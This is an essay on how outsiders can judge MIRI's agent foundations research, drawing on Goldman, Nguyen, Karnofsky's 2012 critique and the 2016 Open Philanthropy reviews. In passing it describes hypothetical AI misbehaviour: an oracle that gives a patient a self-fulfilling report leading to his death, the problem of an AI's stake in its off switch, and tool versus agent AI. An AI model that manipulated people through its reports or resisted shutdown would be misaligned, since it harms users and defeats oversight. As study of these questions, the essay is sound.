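# Can outsiders recognize progress in foundational alignment theory?

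## The claim, the charge against it, and how an outsider can judge experts

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what it is to reason, decide and pursue goals well, and its practitioners hope it will help make advanced AI safe. For many years the work was done mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute until 2013. The agents studied are mostly theoretical and idealized, not AI systems that anyone has built. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) laid out MIRI's research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* and gave the most space to what they called highly reliable agent design. This covered how an agent can model a world that contains the agent itself, what makes a decision good, how to reason about facts that follow from what one knows but take too much computation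 to derive, and how to reason about agents smarter than oneself.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that more computing would settle, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not computed the digit would sensibly give this a probability of about ten percent. But as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction*, the laws of probability forbid this. Under one of those laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In logic, any statement implies a true one, so if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. A perfect reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, the same law makes the probability zero. Ordinary probability theory describes a reasoner who has already drawn every consequence of everything he knows. It offers no rule for how much more confident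 a mathematician should become in the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) after a colleague proves a weaker result about the gaps between primes. Finding such a rule is a typical task for agent foundations.

### Inferential distance and the charge of unfalsifiability

Some researchers in foundational alignment theory believe that their real progress is conceptual and that outsiders will usually fail to recognize it. An outsider here is anyone, even an expert in a nearby field, who has not worked on these problems long enough to share the researchers' motives and methods. The obstacle between outsiders and these researchers is usually called inferential distance. *Inferential Distance*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place, defines it as the number of steps or concepts a person needs to share before the point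 can get across.

The idea comes from *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, an essay by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007). He begins with hunter-gatherer bands of at most 200 people, who had no writing and all shared the same background knowledge. Someone who had found a new oasis had to explain where it was, but never what an oasis is. Anyone who made a claim with no obvious support was therefore a liar or a fool. Yudkowsky thinks that people still react this way, although conclusions in a modern science can be a hundred steps away from anything a layman accepts. He imagines a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. This is a powerful argument to a physicist who grew up on the history of science from Newton to Einstein, but a listener without that history finds it mildly interesting at best. The biologist's confidence looks like arrogance to that listener,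 and the biologist concludes that the listener is an idiot.

Yudkowsky was writing about explanation in general, and he offered the evolutionary story, without experiments, as a plausible account of failures he had observed. He also put the burden on the speaker, who has to start from what the audience already accepts, however many steps back that is. People who defend research that is not legible, meaning that someone without the researcher's background or intuitions cannot check it, apply the same idea to the listener. They say that a listener who sees a hole in an argument should first suspect that he is missing a step. This has some force when the research produces what MIRI later called deconfusion, which means coming to think about a topic without talking nonsense, because a person who never noticed the confusion has little chance of seeing that it has gone. It is also often good advice,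 since most of the holes a layman thinks he has found in a physics textbook are not there. But the layman has other grounds for trusting physics, and it is not obvious what the corresponding grounds are for a small field that has built nothing.

The claim of invisible progress therefore faces the counter-charge that it is unfalsifiable, because it fits every observation. If a reviewer admires the work, its author can take the praise as a sign of progress, and if the reviewer finds nothing of value, the author can put that down to inferential distance. Researchers whose program had stalled years ago could give the same two answers.

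The charge is based on an idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. His favorite example was Einstein's theory of gravity, which implied that starlight passing near the sun bends by a definite amount. Photographs of the 1919 eclipse could have shown that it did not. Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, who traced behavior to feelings of inferiority. On Adler's theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it needs to prove to himself that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who jumps in to save the child needs to prove to himself that he dares to attempt the rescue. Popper could think of no human behavior that the theory would fail to fit, and he considered this a weakness, though Adler's followers saw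 it as a strength. He thought that observations cannot support an unfalsifiable theory in the way they support one they could have contradicted, but he did not think unfalsifiable statements are false or meaningless.

Popper's test applies to the claim that agent foundations work is progress outsiders cannot see, not to the theorems themselves, whose correctness depends on proof. How open that claim is to refutation depends on how its proponents treat it. They can expose it to refutation by making an advance prediction, which records what people will observe before they observe it. MIRI's predictions about the reviewers of its work in 2016 were an attempt to do this.

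### Correctness, significance and relevance

People who disagree about whether a result in agent foundations is good are often answering different questions. They may be judging whether the result is true (*correctness*), whether it advances its own theory (*significance*), or whether it helps make AI safe (*relevance*).

An outside mathematician can judge correctness about as well as an insider can, because checking a written proof doesn't require sympathy with the project. Sometimes a proof rules out a proposal. Soares and Fallenstein recount that Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive way to assign starting probabilities to the sentences of logic in 2013, and that Sawin and Demski showed the same year that no algorithm can even approximate it.

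Significance is harder for an outsider to judge. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution" to the problem of logical uncertainty, and that researchers commonly fall back on listing properties that a good reasoner should intuitively have. One such property is calibration, which means that about 30 percent of the statements to which the reasoner gives a probability of 30 percent should turn out true. An outsider can check whether a given algorithm has this property, but it takes judgment to decide whether the list contains the right properties and whether having them all amounts to good reasoning. An outside mathematician can help make that judgment. Many items on the list go back to logicians and philosophers with no connection to MIRI, among them I. J. Good in 1950 and Ian Hacking in 1967, so someone who knows that literature can say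 whether a new result goes beyond it, but may still miss why the researchers wanted this result rather than a similar one.

A mathematician has no special authority on the relevance of agent foundations, because Soares and Fallenstein's case for it doesn't rest on a theorem. They argue that testing alone cannot justify trust in a system smarter than its makers. They cite an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The circuit it produced instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. They think we also need to understand why a system should behave well, and that this requires some theory first. They draw an analogy to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe made an intelligent argument that no mere mechanism could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal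 player that searches the tree of all possible moves. No computer could finish that search, but the idea gave programmers the concepts they needed to understand the shortcuts that do work. Agent foundations is meant to provide similar concepts for intelligence.

An outsider can follow this argument and still doubt it. Soares and Fallenstein grant that in many cases application has preceded theory. They also say it is unclear how far the standard formal setting for logical uncertainty, in which a reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences of logic, captures the reasoning of a realistic agent. They want to understand why a particular practical system can be expected to solve the abstract problem, but they say this part must wait until practical smarter-than-human systems exist. Even insiders are therefore forecasting when they judge whether the theory will be relevant. Long work on the theory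 may improve that forecast, but so may long work on AI systems. A referee can tell a funder that a proof is correct without showing that the theory will be relevant.

### Goldman's novice and his five sources of evidence

An outsider who cannot settle a question can still ask whom to believe about it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes assessing the issue from assessing the people who testify about it, and describes the first as extremely unpromising for a novice because the experts' training gives them too large an advantage. The standard treatment of the second is *Experts*, in which the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a person who remains a novice can have good reason to trust one supposed expert over a rival. The philosopher John Hardwig had described such trust as necessarily blind, because the novice lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied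 that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have other reasons to think that the expert's are good.

He defines an expert in the strong sense as someone who holds a large body of true beliefs about the main questions of a field and has the skill to answer new ones. In a weaker sense, an expert only needs to know the existing evidence and arguments and what prominent people in the field make of them. Nobody disputes that MIRI's researchers are experts on agent foundations in the weaker sense, which their years of work guarantee. But those years don't guarantee that they are experts in the strong sense, which is what a funder cares about.

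Goldman then divides what experts say into *esoteric* statements, whose truth the novice cannot determine, and *exoteric* ones, which he can check. Some esoteric statements use vocabulary he does not know, while others he understands but still cannot assess. A statement can also be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Goldman's example is a forecast that Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130. Ordinary people could not check it when he wrote, but anyone in the city on that day will be able to do so by looking up.

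He names five sources of evidence for a novice who has to choose between experts: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Novices can seldom judge experts' arguments directly, because they lack the knowledge to assess most of the premises or how strongly those premises support the conclusion. But arguments can help indirectly. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes, and the opponent never answers her rebuttals, novices may infer that she knows more, even if they can't judge any of the rebuttals. Goldman calls this a delicate matter, because quickness and polish can come from practice at debating. The inference is also difficult when only one side knows the field's terminology. If an insider answers each objection by saying that the critic has not understood,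 novices can't tell whether the insider knows better or is evading the objection.

Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions about the drug, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. The gap alone does not prove bias, since companies may choose to sponsor studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole research community shares. To win funding, its members may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders, who will have trouble noticing because everyone they could ask belongs to the community.

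The drug figures also illustrate the *likelihood ratio*, the standard measure of the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the sponsor's name is missing from one of these studies, and before reading it you think a nonprofit and a company are equally likely to have paid for it. If the study is unfavorable, the likelihood ratio for "a nonprofit paid" is 0.38 / 0.05 = 7.6, so the odds go from 1:1 to 7.6:1, a probability of about 88 percent. If the study is not unfavorable, the ratio is 0.62 / 0.95, or about 0.65, and the probability falls only to about 39 percent. If both kinds of sponsor produced unfavorable studies equally often, the ratio would be 1 and you would learn nothing about who paid from the study's result.

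An unfalsifiable claim is one for which every possible observation has a ratio of 1, so the ratio gives a graded version of Popper's test. It also limits how someone can defend progress that outsiders don't see. If outsiders are equally likely to be unimpressed whether or not the progress is real, they are also equally likely to be impressed, because the two probabilities add up to one in each case. Anyone who dismisses a hostile review on these grounds must therefore dismiss a friendly one too. The defender can fairly say that outsiders sometimes recognize progress, which makes their praise stronger evidence than their indifference. But then their indifference is still some evidence against progress, and a long run of it is considerable evidence.

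Goldman uses the same ratio to work out what agreement among experts is worth. Imagine a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, a thousand followers who share it add nothing. In general, suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H and that expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the likelihood ratio by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

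If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities are 1, and so is the factor. His agreement still adds nothing if he follows X only 80 percent of the time, or 40, but does so equally often whether H is true or false. It counts only if he had some chance of catching X's mistake, either because he reached H by a separate route or because he went through X's reasons, looked for objections that X had missed, and found that they failed. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but he denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and thinks the formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, whether Y would have caught the mistake is the right question to ask of a small field whose members learned its problems from one another. Goldman treats appraisals and credentials as a special case of agreement, since the people who award a credential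 certify that the holder has mastered methods and facts which they themselves accept. Appraisals and credentials therefore have the same weakness as other kinds of agreement.

Track records are probably a novice's best evidence of expertise. Someone who keeps making claims that outsiders can't check until later, and keeps being right, must have some way of knowing that others lack. A novice can see that a mechanic has repaired a car, or that engineers have landed a spacecraft on the moon, without understanding how they did it. When there are very many possible answers, luck is a poor explanation for finding the right one. Goldman adds that once outsiders have verified a few experts, they can identify others, because those experts train students and can vouch for colleagues. It is hard to verify those first experts in agent foundations, because outsiders can't check a claim like "This concept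 will matter for aligning a smarter-than-human system" until someone builds such a system and finds out. A track record would have to come from more modest claims that can be checked sooner.

### Nguyen's cognitive islands

Some fields may have no such statements. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen calls a field *obvious* if it produces results that non-experts can recognize as successes. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because planes rarely crash, which also gives passengers reason to trust the profession's licenses and journals. A field is *subtle* if it offers no such test. Nguyen's examples include number theory, where he says that he, as a non-expert, can't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. Particle physics is also subtle, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see that reactors and bombs work. A subtle field with no such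 link to an obvious one is a *cognitive island*, where only experts can recognize experts. Nguyen thinks that morality and aesthetics are likely islands and that philosophy may be one. He allows for degrees, and suggests the name *cognitive swamp* for a field, such as high finance before the mortgage crash, in which tests exist but are hard for outsiders to reach.

Nguyen does not discuss agent foundations, but his terms separate its parts quite well. The proofs are on the mainland, because the field borrows its standards of proof from mathematics, which engineers have relied on for centuries. Judgments of significance come much closer to being an island. Judgments of relevance would have a bridge to the mainland if people who build AI systems came to depend on the theory's results, as nuclear engineers depend on particle physics.

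A complete novice on one of Nguyen's islands cannot tell who the experts are, but a partial expert can recognize someone better than himself. Nguyen's example is a student whose academic adviser keeps producing arguments that the student had not thought of and, after consideration, finds better than his own. The student uses his own judgment throughout and still has good reason to rank the adviser above himself. A mathematician who spends some months on agent foundations could come to rate its researchers in the same way, and this is the best argument for telling skeptics to study the subject before they judge it.

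The same procedure can also entrench error, because on an island you pick your experts with the very judgment you want them to check. If that judgment is roughly sound, they will improve it, but if it is badly off, you will pick people who share the error, take their agreement as confirmation, and grow more confident in it. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*, and unlike the familiar political kind, it can form without anyone being lazy or dishonest. On the mainland, a visible failure eventually interrupts the process, but an island has no such check. So a skeptic who studies agent foundations and comes back convinced may have crossed the inferential distance or may have acquired the field's mistakes along with its concepts, and an onlooker could not tell which. Selection makes the problem worse, since those who remain unconvinced tend to leave rather than become insiders.

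Nguyen looks for a way out and does not find a good one. One proposal is to let every source influence you, whether or not you think it reliable. In Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, this policy leads people toward the truth only if those who are more confident are also more often right. Otherwise it spreads the most deeply entrenched beliefs. Drawing on the philosopher Sarah McGrath's work on moral expertise, Nguyen also argues that the inhabitants of an island cannot agree on a neutral credential. People with different views of the subject choose different experts, or rank the same experts differently, so appealing to expert opinion reproduces the original disagreement. A grantmaker in this position has to choose its advisers before it can take their advice. Critics will say that insiders have a stake in the answer, while insiders can object that outsiders are too far from the field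 to judge it.

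## Holden Karnofsky's assessment of the Singularity Institute, 2012

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. GiveWell had until recently limited itself to areas such as international aid, but its new branch, GiveWell Labs, would consider any cause, and people kept asking about the institute.

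Karnofsky had known MIRI's ideas since 2007 and did not dismiss them. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He doubted that donating to MIRI would do much good, but for years he was unsure he was competent to say so. MIRI's argument seemed to him to skip important steps, but he thought he might well be misunderstanding it. People who appeal to inferential distance ask critics for this kind of self-doubt. It took long conversations with supporters, and with non-supporters who he thought understood the issues, to convince him that his objections were more than the "layman's misunderstandings" that some supporters had taken them for.

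### What Karnofsky asked for

A year earlier, Karnofsky had discussed the institute with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported it, and GiveWell (2011) published the conversation. Tallinn hoped for research on safety devices such as tripwires, which would shut an AI system down if its behavior departed from expected norms. He granted that the value of such tools was hard to assess because no one knew how long it would be before they might be needed. "That's exactly my issue though," Karnofsky replied. In much of the 2012 post he tries to judge the researchers instead, as a donor has to when the research can't be judged by its use.

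Karnofsky thought that with stakes as large as the institute claimed, good arguments should have won it more impressive endorsements. Supporters pointed to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. But Karnofsky knew of no statement by either man agreeing with the institute's specific views, and he suspected from their talks that they disagreed. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky would have changed his view somewhat if both had clearly and publicly endorsed the institute's arguments.

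He also wanted achievements that people outside the field could recognize, such as a commercially viable invention or a prestigious award. Many people around MIRI seemed to credit themselves with special insight into rationality, and they offered the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on the subject, as evidence. Karnofsky had read most of the essays, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he compared them to essays on the qualities of a good basketball player, which can be enjoyable and accurate even if the author can't play. Recognizable achievements would also have given the institute a *feedback loop*, in which people try something, see how it goes and adjust. The goals he found in its plans were either routine, like a new website, or vague, like publishing more papers.

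He also objected to how the institute handled disagreement. When its arguments won little support, it seemed to conclude that the people who rejected them were less rational, instead of sharpening or reexamining the arguments. He thought it was also too inclined to hire people who shared its preconceptions and to listen mainly to critics who shared them. If he was right, an outsider could learn very little from agreement within the institute, because its members had been selected partly for sharing its preconceptions.

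Karnofsky set conditions that MIRI could meet. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorized replies, and said new achievements or endorsements might also change his mind.

### The dispute over tool AI

Karnofsky also challenged the substance of MIRI's program. The institute wanted a theory of "Friendliness" that would give the first vastly superhuman AI goals in harmony with human ones. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if someone switched on such an AI without experiments, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument that its design was Friendly. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers prove a scheme secure and later find an error in the proof, or find that their formal definition of security was the wrong one. Checking the proof can't be relied on to catch the second kind of failure, because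 the proof can be valid even when the definition is wrong. He also thought it more than 90 percent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or close to nonsensical.

His best-known objection concerned what he called *tool AI*. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. A far more intelligent system could likewise work out which action would best serve a given aim and report its findings, leaving people to decide whether to act. MIRI seemed to assume that advanced AI would instead be an *agent*, which carries out the action itself. Karnofsky found almost no public argument for this assumption, and he treated this as evidence against the institute's general competence.

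Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) used facts an outsider could check to answer the charge that MIRI had neglected tool AI. AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not seen tool AI as the obvious solution, and the leading textbook discussed AI risk without mentioning it. Several other critics had called MIRI silly for overlooking an obvious solution, and each meant a different one.

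The rest of Yudkowsky's answer was harder to follow. He argued that tool AI sounds safe only when described in English. A system that plans for hard problems can't examine every possible plan, so its advice will depend on the shortcuts in its search as well as on what the user wants. The advice is also difficult to explain, since a chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. And a system whose only goal is to give accurate reports can still do harm. In an example he took from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will soon die, because it predicts that he will kill himself on hearing this, which would remove the disease at no cost and make the report true.

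Yudkowsky wrote that seeing such problems in advance takes years of practice at reading mathematics for what it would do in the real world, and that people without this practice don't know what they are missing. He denied that this was an argument from authority, but admitted that it leaves the problem of identifying who has the skill. He proposed a test in which someone would give him a sufficiently precise design for a tool AI, and he would show a neutral judge how the mathematics would go wrong.

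In the comments, Karnofsky proposed a design based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. A program would compute AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, and people would carry it out only once it looked safe. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts its own sensory input by combining a huge number of programs, and that nobody knows what the parts of those programs represent. People can therefore give AIXI a goal about what it will sense, but not about the outside world. He described removing this limitation as an unsolved problem.

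There was no neutral judge, but a mathematician with no connection to MIRI could have looked up Hutter's equations and checked the reply. Once a critic had made a precise proposal, outsiders could understand at least some of what the specialists saw. But no one can tell from the equations whether a flaw in AIXI reveals much about the systems people would actually build.

### What MIRI conceded

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's post and replied that its complaints were generally either correct, especially about past organizational competence, or incorrect but not yet answered by MIRI in clear writing. He put the tool AI objection in the second group. He therefore still thought Karnofsky was missing something, but he made it MIRI's job to explain what. Karnofsky counted the reply significantly in MIRI's favor.

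In the comments under Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser was blunter about the past. When he took over and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He had no management experience, and had solved most problems by reading what experts recommended and asking people who had solved them before. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organization and had known it. One commenter suggested that if MIRI had neglected the basic books on running a nonprofit, some of its disagreements with mainstream AI researchers might also come from neglecting the basics.

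Muehlhauser published a full response in July. He agreed that MIRI's arguments were often vague and that it lacked impressive endorsements, though he said it had not tried very hard to get them. He favored quick tests of MIRI's work where feasible, but thought that developing commercial products would distract from research and that thirty-year forecasts could not provide quick feedback. He also said that a book the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing on machine superintelligence would cover only a small part of what researchers at MIRI and at Bostrom's institute had worked out in conversation. That may have been true, but donors could not judge the quality of work that had not been written down.

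Both replies described MIRI's task broadly. Yudkowsky wanted experts on the whole problem of AI risk, who would learn whatever skills it required, including how to judge whether tool AI was a good idea. Karnofsky accepted that this weakened some of his criticisms, but he said it also raised the standard the institute had to meet. A group developing one particular theory can say what it expects to produce and when, and donors can hold it to that. Donors have little to judge except the quality of a group's people if the group promises to do whatever will reduce the risk.

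### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell Labs and was later renamed Coefficient Giving. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) lists the risks of advanced AI first. He gave the full history in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

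Karnofsky recalled that in 2012 he had assumed any very important topic would have a community of recognized experts. MIRI's staff did not seem to him to be those experts, and the real experts were not endorsing MIRI. He thought the easiest explanation was that they had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to make them, and he guessed that these involved tools and agents.

Karnofsky later came to think that this explanation was wrong. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risks MIRI discussed, or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss those risks. Karnofsky had also skimmed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before it was published, and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though more clearly and carefully stated. He would have strongly predicted that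 AI researchers would ignore or attack it. But it drew a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that aligning an AI's values with human ones was a problem. Friends in the field told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. The criticisms he saw did not persuade him, and he saw no AI researcher argue from anything like his distinction between tools and agents. By early 2015, after hearing reports from a conference on the subject, he considered his guess about hidden counterarguments "falsified."

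He reconstructed the prediction about the book's reception afterwards. But he published his complaint about missing endorsements and his tool AI argument in 2012, which limits how much memory could have changed the story.

He also found the argument about tools less convincing than before, because in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, it might be much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He had become less strict about feedback loops too, after reading about the history of science and philanthropy and finding more successes without them than he expected. He still considered them very valuable and thought it unwise to bet on an idea merely because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws.

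Karnofsky had grown closer to the effective altruism community, a movement to do as much good as possible in which concern about AI was common, and one of his housemates had worked at Bostrom's institute. One could therefore suspect that he had simply joined the group he was judging. He called his changing social circle a relatively minor factor, but he also wrote that greater trust in the community had made him more inclined to believe its arguments. Someone inside Nguyen's runaway echo chamber would have much the same experience. However, the evidence Karnofsky weighted most heavily was the reaction of AI researchers, most of whom did not belong to the community.

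### Accepting the problem without accepting the research

The reversal is weaker evidence for MIRI's research than it may seem. Karnofsky had taken AI risk seriously since at least 2010, and in 2012 he already called reducing extinction risks a fairly promising area for philanthropy. His explanation for the experts' silence changed most. None of his reasons was a technical result of MIRI's. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him asking who at MIRI was doing what. Muehlhauser told him that a researcher named Paul was developing probabilistic metamathematics, which had come out of a workshop. The 2016 account does not mention that work, and Karnofsky did not revisit his estimate that the theory of Friendliness would very probably prove irrelevant.

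Someone can believe that advanced AI is dangerous and still expect nothing from the study of idealized agents. The reception of *Superintelligence* would probably have been much the same whether MIRI's mathematics was advancing or had stalled, so it is almost no evidence either way about the mathematics. It does support MIRI's judgment about which problems deserve attention, and Karnofsky credited the community around MIRI with "genuine early insight" into a cause that others later took seriously. However, their later agreement does not prove that the danger is real.

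Of Goldman's five sources of evidence, the agreement of other experts mattered most to both Karnofsky's skepticism and his reversal. As an example, assume a researcher who examines an argument has a 50% chance of endorsing it if it is sound and no chance if it is unsound. If ten researchers examine it independently and none endorses it, the likelihood ratio for its soundness is 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000. If the ten never examined it, the ratio is 1, and their silence isn't evidence either way. In 2012 Karnofsky treated AI researchers' silence as though they had examined the arguments. By 2016 he believed that most had not, and that no established field had the relevant expertise.

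The other four sources counted against MIRI in 2012 or gave little guidance. It had few credentials, and the clearest parts of its track record concerned management. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22 percent of that year's budget. Its later improvement as an organization impressed Karnofsky, but good management is only indirect evidence of good mathematics. Like any charity, it needed donations and so had an interest in being believed. Karnofsky had also counted MIRI's failure to answer his objections against it, which is the indirect test of arguments that Goldman allows a novice. Once Yudkowsky answered, the test gave a less clear result. One reader of the exchange wrote that he could almost feel his opinion shift back and forth with each point, because he was unable to judge them.

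Karnofsky concluded in 2016 that he should be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence against an argument. This is sound when experts haven't examined the argument. But it was not a reason to discount the lack of enthusiasm for MIRI's research among the technical reviewers who read its papers for Open Philanthropy that year.

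## Open Philanthropy's review of five MIRI results, 2016

When Open Philanthropy considered a grant to MIRI in 2016, it had trouble finding people who were clearly qualified to judge the research, because much of it fell outside any academic subfield. Open Philanthropy therefore consulted its four technical advisors, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who all did AI research at universities or companies. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its bearing on safety, and talked with MIRI's staff many times. Finally, Dewey, Karnofsky, the advisors and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, met for a day to discuss their views.

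MIRI put forward five recent results it considered particularly noteworthy, all in highly reliable agent design. One was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about theorem-proving software that reasons about its own logic. The other four concerned logical uncertainty: two finished papers, a rough draft by Vadim Kosoy, and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. MIRI presented logical induction in person to Dewey and Christiano and asked for confidentiality, so no external reviewer saw it. The selection leaned toward newer researchers because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional hire would contribute. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid older work on which Christiano might have collaborated.

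Beckstead's instructions came close to separating correctness, significance and relevance. He asked the external reviewers, who were professors, whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved the understanding of how someone reasons when he can't work out every consequence of what he knows. These reviewers did not have to judge relevance. He asked the advisors how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, leaving aside whether the agenda was worth pursuing, and then how useful more work of this kind would be for addressing AI risk.

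### What MIRI said beforehand

Before the reviews came in, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict them. He also invited MIRI to say so if it thought the exercise was a waste of time, and to suggest a better one. Soares later published MIRI's statements as appendices to his replies to the reviewers, in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

Yudkowsky thought that progress in AI safety currently looks mainly like conceptual clarity, and he gave the off switch as an example. People often joke that it might be dangerous to be the person holding an AI's off switch. Stuart Armstrong went further and proposed "utility indifference", which means designing an AI to have no preference about whether anyone switches it off. MIRI found that the proposal completely failed. Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress, because a student who has seen the proposal and its failure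 knows that there is an open problem to solve before building anything.

He expected the techniques that people could eventually use in a safe AI to have "very simple cores". Each would take about three paragraphs to explain, and any reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for five years would think he could have had the idea himself. He saw a hard-looking MIRI proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused and was grasping at complicated results to understand the subject slightly better. He compared the simple core concept of causal models with the difficult results that Judea Pearl went on to prove about them.

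Both important and trivial ideas can look obvious in hindsight, so a reviewer who thinks "I could have thought of that" cannot tell from that reaction whether the idea is important. Outsiders eventually got other evidence about Pearl's models, because researchers in many fields found them useful. Yudkowsky warned that similar evidence in AI safety might take a long time to arrive.

Soares estimated how likely a reviewer was to call each paper "good", "meh" or "bad", though he warned that he had not thought very hard about the numbers. He expected external reviewers to find *Inductive Coherence*, one of the two finished papers on logical uncertainty, well written and correct, but to wonder whether the mathematics was hard and what it was for. He thought people would complain that the other, the theorem-proving paper, ignored standard simplifications. He expected the advisors to be kinder about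 progress on MIRI's agenda, and gave *Inductive Coherence* a 45 percent chance of "good" and the theorem-proving paper 50 percent. He gave them only a 20 and 15 percent chance, respectively, of being considered good for reducing AI risk. He wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if the reviewers found serious technical flaws.

### What the reviewers wrote

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains most of the reviews of the three finished papers. The most favorable was the only external review of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which is about software that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable. Gödel showed that a consistent logical system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the old version can't simply prove that a new version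 using exactly the same logic is acceptable. Fallenstein and Kumar worked with a tower of systems. A program that can get through *n* rounds of checking its successors is replaced by one that can get through *n* − 1, and a taller tower requires a stronger assumption about the existence of very large sets. They built a prototype that proves the necessary theorems automatically in HOL, a logic that mathematicians and engineers use for computer-checked proofs.

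As far as the reviewer knew, nobody had built such a tower of any desired height in a general-purpose logic before. The reviewer called the results "an important milestone" and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also pointed out that the authors had not applied the method to any actual self-updating program and seemed not to have built the proof checker that such a program would need. Soares agreed with this assessment.

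The advisors were less enthusiastic about the paper's value for safety. One thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work he knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research", because he expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helps. These opinions are compatible, since a result can be significant without being relevant to safety.

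No program can assign probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic in a way that fully obeys the laws of probability. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Abram Demski and Soares, shows that there is a program whose probabilities approach this ideal the longer it runs. The same program also exploits any pattern in which sentences are provable, not much later than a fast program could have spotted it.

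One external reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct but didn't see why these properties were the right ones to want. The reviewer also objected that the running time was doubly exponential, meaning it grows like 2^(2^n), which has 309 digits at *n* = 10. After a quick look at a few other MIRI papers, the reviewer described the researchers as smart people with "no real computer science sensibilities", but warned that some of these impressions should be taken with a huge grain of salt. The other external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and thought the paper's importance was largely subjective.

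Soares agreed with the second reviewer about the paper considered on its own. He did not mind the running time, because he was looking for an ideal of good reasoning, not a practical method. The existing ideals could not be computed at all, so he counted any algorithm, however slow, as an improvement. An outsider can verify the running time, but whether it matters depends on the theory's purpose.

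### A paper about coins and gamblers

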